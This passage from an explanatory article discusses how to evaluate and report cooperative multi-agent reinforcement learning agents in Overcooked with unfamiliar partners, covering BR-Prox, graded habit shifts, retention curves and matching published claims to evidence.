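But those extreme results may be the ones that matter. Suppose an agent has a BR-Prox of 0.80 with 16 partners and zero with four others. Its ordinary mean is 0.64, but its interquartile mean is 0.80, the same as for an agent that reaches 0.80 with all 20. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the values, but here it also excludes the four failures.

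Testers use scripts largely to find such failures, so they should also report the lowest ratio. With many partners and few games, the lowest ratio may partly reflect bad luck. Testers can check this by running new games with that partner, or they can report the mean of the lowest tenth of the ratios, which is less sensitive to chance.

Wang and colleagues also recommend a *95% confidence interval*. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval's width depends on what counts as a repetition. In the kitchens, Wang and colleagues tested agents from five training runs with at least 20 partners each, for 50 games per partner. That makes at least 5,000 games per method in each kitchen, but only five separately trained agents. An interval calculated as if every game were independent would be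 very narrow, but it would describe those five agents rather than the training method.

Small leads should be interpreted with caution. In the published football results, TrajDiv's BR-Prox was 0.81 (interval 0.75 to 0.89) and FCP's was 0.78 (interval 0.72 to 0.85). Because the intervals overlap so much, the difference is little evidence that TrajDiv is better.

### The best response is only an estimate

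The main weakness of BR-Prox is that nobody knows the true best response in a game as large as Overcooked. Wang and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning, which may produce a mediocre policy. If the best possible score with a partner is 400 but the trained "best response" scores only 200, an ego agent that scores 180 gets a BR-Prox of 0.90 instead of the correct 0.45.

Underestimating the best possible score with a partner inflates every ego agent's ratio by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking with that partner alone. But it gives that partner too much weight in an average over partners. Halving the estimate doubles that weight.

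If the ratio is above 1, the ego agent has beaten the supposed best response, so the best-response score is too low. That score can also be too low when the ratio is below 1. Testers can reduce this error by training several best responses for each partner and dividing by the highest score that any policy, including the ego agents under test, has achieved with that partner. They should also publish the raw returns so that others can recalculate the ratios if someone finds a better response.

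The ratio is also unstable when the best possible score is very low. If the best response delivers two soups per game, one extra soup changes the ego agent's ratio for that game by 0.5.

### Varying the strength of a habit

A script follows its habit all the time, while most people with the same preference are probably less strict. A *graded shift* tests the range in between. The tester mixes an ordinary partner policy ρ with a habit *h*, so that the partner follows the habit on a share δ of its steps:

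ρ_δ(a | s) = (1 − δ) · ρ(a | s) + δ · h(a | s)

The tester then plots the ego agent's score against δ, from 0 for the ordinary partner to 1 for the pure habit. Two agents can score equally badly at δ = 1 even if one loses points steadily as δ rises and the other plays well until δ reaches 0.8. The second would be a much better partner for someone with a mild preference.

The tomato scripts of Yu and colleagues provide two rough points on such a curve. In Distant Tomato, the baseline agents scored 165 to 180 with a script that spent half of its time on tomatoes, and 16 to 23 with one that spent all of its time on them. The scores collapse somewhere between the two, but two points don't show where. The first script spends its remaining time on deliveries instead of playing normally, so it isn't a true halfway point.

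If a habit takes several steps, the partner shouldn't choose between the habit and its ordinary policy at every step. When fetching a tomato, for example, it may turn back before reaching the tomatoes. The tester can instead let the partner choose once per trip, and δ is then the share of trips on which it follows the habit.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) includes curves of this kind. Its training method evaluates each policy as if the partner's action probabilities could shift in a harmful direction, with a penalty for large shifts. An adjustable setting controls how risk-averse the resulting agent is. The paper compares these agents with agents from a version of the method without risk aversion and from a method that repeatedly computes Nash equilibria.

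During the test, the ego agent plays with a partner that follows its trained policy except on a share δ of steps, when it takes one fixed action, such as moving in a certain direction. Gonzales and colleagues plot *retention*, the share of the original score that remains, R(δ)/R(0). They average 200 games at each δ. At δ = 0.3 in Cramped Room, moderately risk-averse agents retained 60% to 80% of their score. The least risk-averse agents and both comparison methods retained less than 40%.

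High retention can reflect a low starting score, as it does in Stag Hunt, another game in the same study. Players collect either stags or hares. A hare earns its holder 2 points whatever the partner holds, while a stag earns 4 if the partner also has one and nothing otherwise. The most risk-averse agents settled on hares, so they retained most of their score when the partner deviated. But their teams had earned only about 20 points before the deviation, while teams that hunted stags had earned about 60. A stag team that kept only 40% of its score would still have 24 points, more than the hare teams started with. Retention curves should therefore appear alongside raw scores, which Gonzales and colleagues also plot.

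Retention also doesn't show how much of a loss was avoidable. Suppose an agent's score falls from 300 to 180, a retention of 60%, when the partner wastes 30% of its steps. If the best response to the same partner scores only 200, the agent still achieves 90% of what is possible, and the partner accounts for most of the drop. Dividing the agent's score by the best possible score at each level of δ would show how much the agent could have improved.

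The kitchen results come from one training run in one small kitchen, and each agent plays with a partner trained by the same method. They illustrate a useful way to present a change in behaviour, but they are weak evidence that risk-averse training is better in general.

Researchers can also arrange different partners along a scale. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* sorts test partners by how often they are out of the ego agent's sight and divides them into four equal groups. It then compares the full PIP agent with a version that receives no information from PIP's estimates of where the partner is and what it will do. The full agent did better in every group, with the largest gap for the partners it saw least. A single average could not show when the estimates help. The partners may also differ in other ways, so time out of sight might not explain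 the whole pattern.

### What a report should contain

A reader needs the following information to judge a test with unfamiliar partners.

- *The partner's rule and code.* "Always puts onions in a pot" doesn't specify what the script does when every pot is full. The version of the game matters too. Yu and colleagues used two versions of Overcooked, and in the original release of the newer one, a cook has to press "interact" to start a full pot. They changed this so that pots with three ingredients start by themselves. The scores in *PopGen* with two scripts that differ only in whether they start the pot show how much such a detail can matter.

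- *The partner's distance from every compared method's training pool.* The report should name the measure and, if it uses event counts, the agent that played with the partners. Yu and colleagues give this distance for HSP's pool only.

- *The best possible score with the partner, and how the researchers estimated it.* Without this, a low score could come from the partner or from the ego agent.

- *Separate results for each partner, starting position and training run.* With the Onion Placement and Delivery script in Asymmetric Advantages, FCP's agent scored 365 in one position and 231 in the other. The published average of 298 describes neither. Averages over training runs can be just as misleading. With Tomato Placement in Many Orders, MEP averaged 226 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 61. Four runs at 256 and one at 104 would give those figures, but so would five runs spread evenly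 from 140 to 312. In the first case, a user could avoid the problem by discarding one bad agent.

- *Scores with familiar partners.* These make the drop visible, but only after scaling. Suppose an agent scores 200 with a partner from its training pool who allows 250, and 300 with a script that allows 500. Its raw score rises by 100, while its BR-Prox falls from 0.80 to 0.60. In Asymmetric Advantages, where a helpful script raised every method's score above its score with human proxies, raw scores could hide a drop in the same way.

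- *The worst result as well as the average.* The report should name the partner and the training run that produced it, so that others can investigate the failure.

- *Counts of the behaviour that explains the score.* Yu and colleagues give such counts for the games with people, but only scores for the games with scripts. A count of the onions that FCP's agent added to the Tomato Placement script's pots would have shown directly why it scored 16.

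- *Training details for every method.* Yu and colleagues retrained the baselines themselves, with the same amount of training as HSP. In Asymmetric Advantages, the best scores that earlier papers had reported with the same human proxies were 141 and 85 in the two positions. Their own version of MEP scored 292 and 203. Differences in implementation can therefore be larger than differences between methods, and scores copied from another paper are a poor baseline.

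The table shows how much of this four studies provide. The PIP column covers that paper's main results.

| Item | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | PIP | Gonzales and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from each method's pool | HSP's pool only | Plots of behaviour, but no distances | No | No pools; δ gives the size of the change |
| Best possible score | No | Yes, estimated by training | No | No |
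| Separate results | By script and position | By the partners' skill level | By layout and by how often partners are out of sight | By δ |
| Scores with familiar partners | No | No | No | Yes, at δ = 0 |
| Worst result | Visible in the script scores | No | No | Visible at the largest δ |
| Counts of the ego agent's behaviour | With people only | No | Partly, as changes in its choice of actions | In Stag Hunt only |

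Papers most often omit the best possible score and scores with familiar partners. Researchers who still have the trained agents could add both without recruiting anyone. Familiar-partner scores require only more games, while the best possible score also requires training a new policy for each test partner. Newer papers aren't consistently more complete. The recent PIP paper chose its kitchen partners with the ZSC-Eval procedure, but its main results are raw rewards averaged over 12 partners.

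A common scale would be especially useful for PIP because its three games have different rewards and partners. The paper warns that the mining game can't be compared directly with the other two because it uses official bots. BR-Prox would show how close PIP came to the best possible score in each game, although the games would still test different skills.

### Matching claims to evidence

A single script is enough to disprove a broad claim about an agent, but not to establish one. If an agent scores almost nothing with a tomato cook when a good score is possible, it doesn't work with every partner. If it does well, that shows only that it can handle this tomato cook.

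| Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| High BR-Prox with the Onion Placement script | "Handles a partner who only places onions in this kitchen" |
| High BR-Prox with several scripts that are far from the training pool | "Handles these unfamiliar fixed habits" |
| Steady BR-Prox up to δ = 0.6 | "Copes with a partner who follows this habit on up to 60% of steps" |
| High cross-play score | "Works with separately trained agents of the same kind" |
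| Higher scores with people than other agents achieve | "Scored higher with these participants, in these kitchens and under these instructions" |
| Higher rankings from people | "These participants preferred it as a partner" |

A claim that a policy "works well with people" needs evidence from people, preferably ones who resemble the expected users and play in more than one kitchen. The writer should also specify whether "well" refers to scores or preferences, since the two measures led to different conclusions about HSP in Distant Tomato.

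Published claims are sometimes broader than the results behind them. Yu and colleagues state in their abstract that HSP earns higher rewards than the baselines with human models, scripts and real people. Their tables support this for only some kitchens and scripts. With people, for instance, HSP had the lowest average in Distant Tomato.

The PIP paper makes a more precise main claim, that PIP had the highest mean performance among the compared methods in all three games, and its tables support this. Its human study covers less, because the 66 participants played only Burrito, and only with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, another recent method. The study doesn't show that people would do better with PIP than with FCP or MEP, or that the result would hold in Overcooked.

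Gonzales and colleagues conclude that risk aversion makes policies "fundamentally more adaptive" to changes in a partner's behaviour. They base this partly on games between agents trained with different methods, where moderately risk-averse agents received two to three times as much reward as their Nash-based partners. But both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so the difference presumably comes from the extra rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot. The difference shows that the risk-averse agent did more of these steps, not that the pair delivered more soup. High retention doesn't prove that an agent adapts either, since the hare hunters achieved it by choosing an option that gives the same reward whatever the partner does. The kitchen curves support the narrower claim that moderately risk-averse agents in Cramped Room lost a smaller share of their score when a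 familiar partner sometimes made a fixed, unhelpful move.
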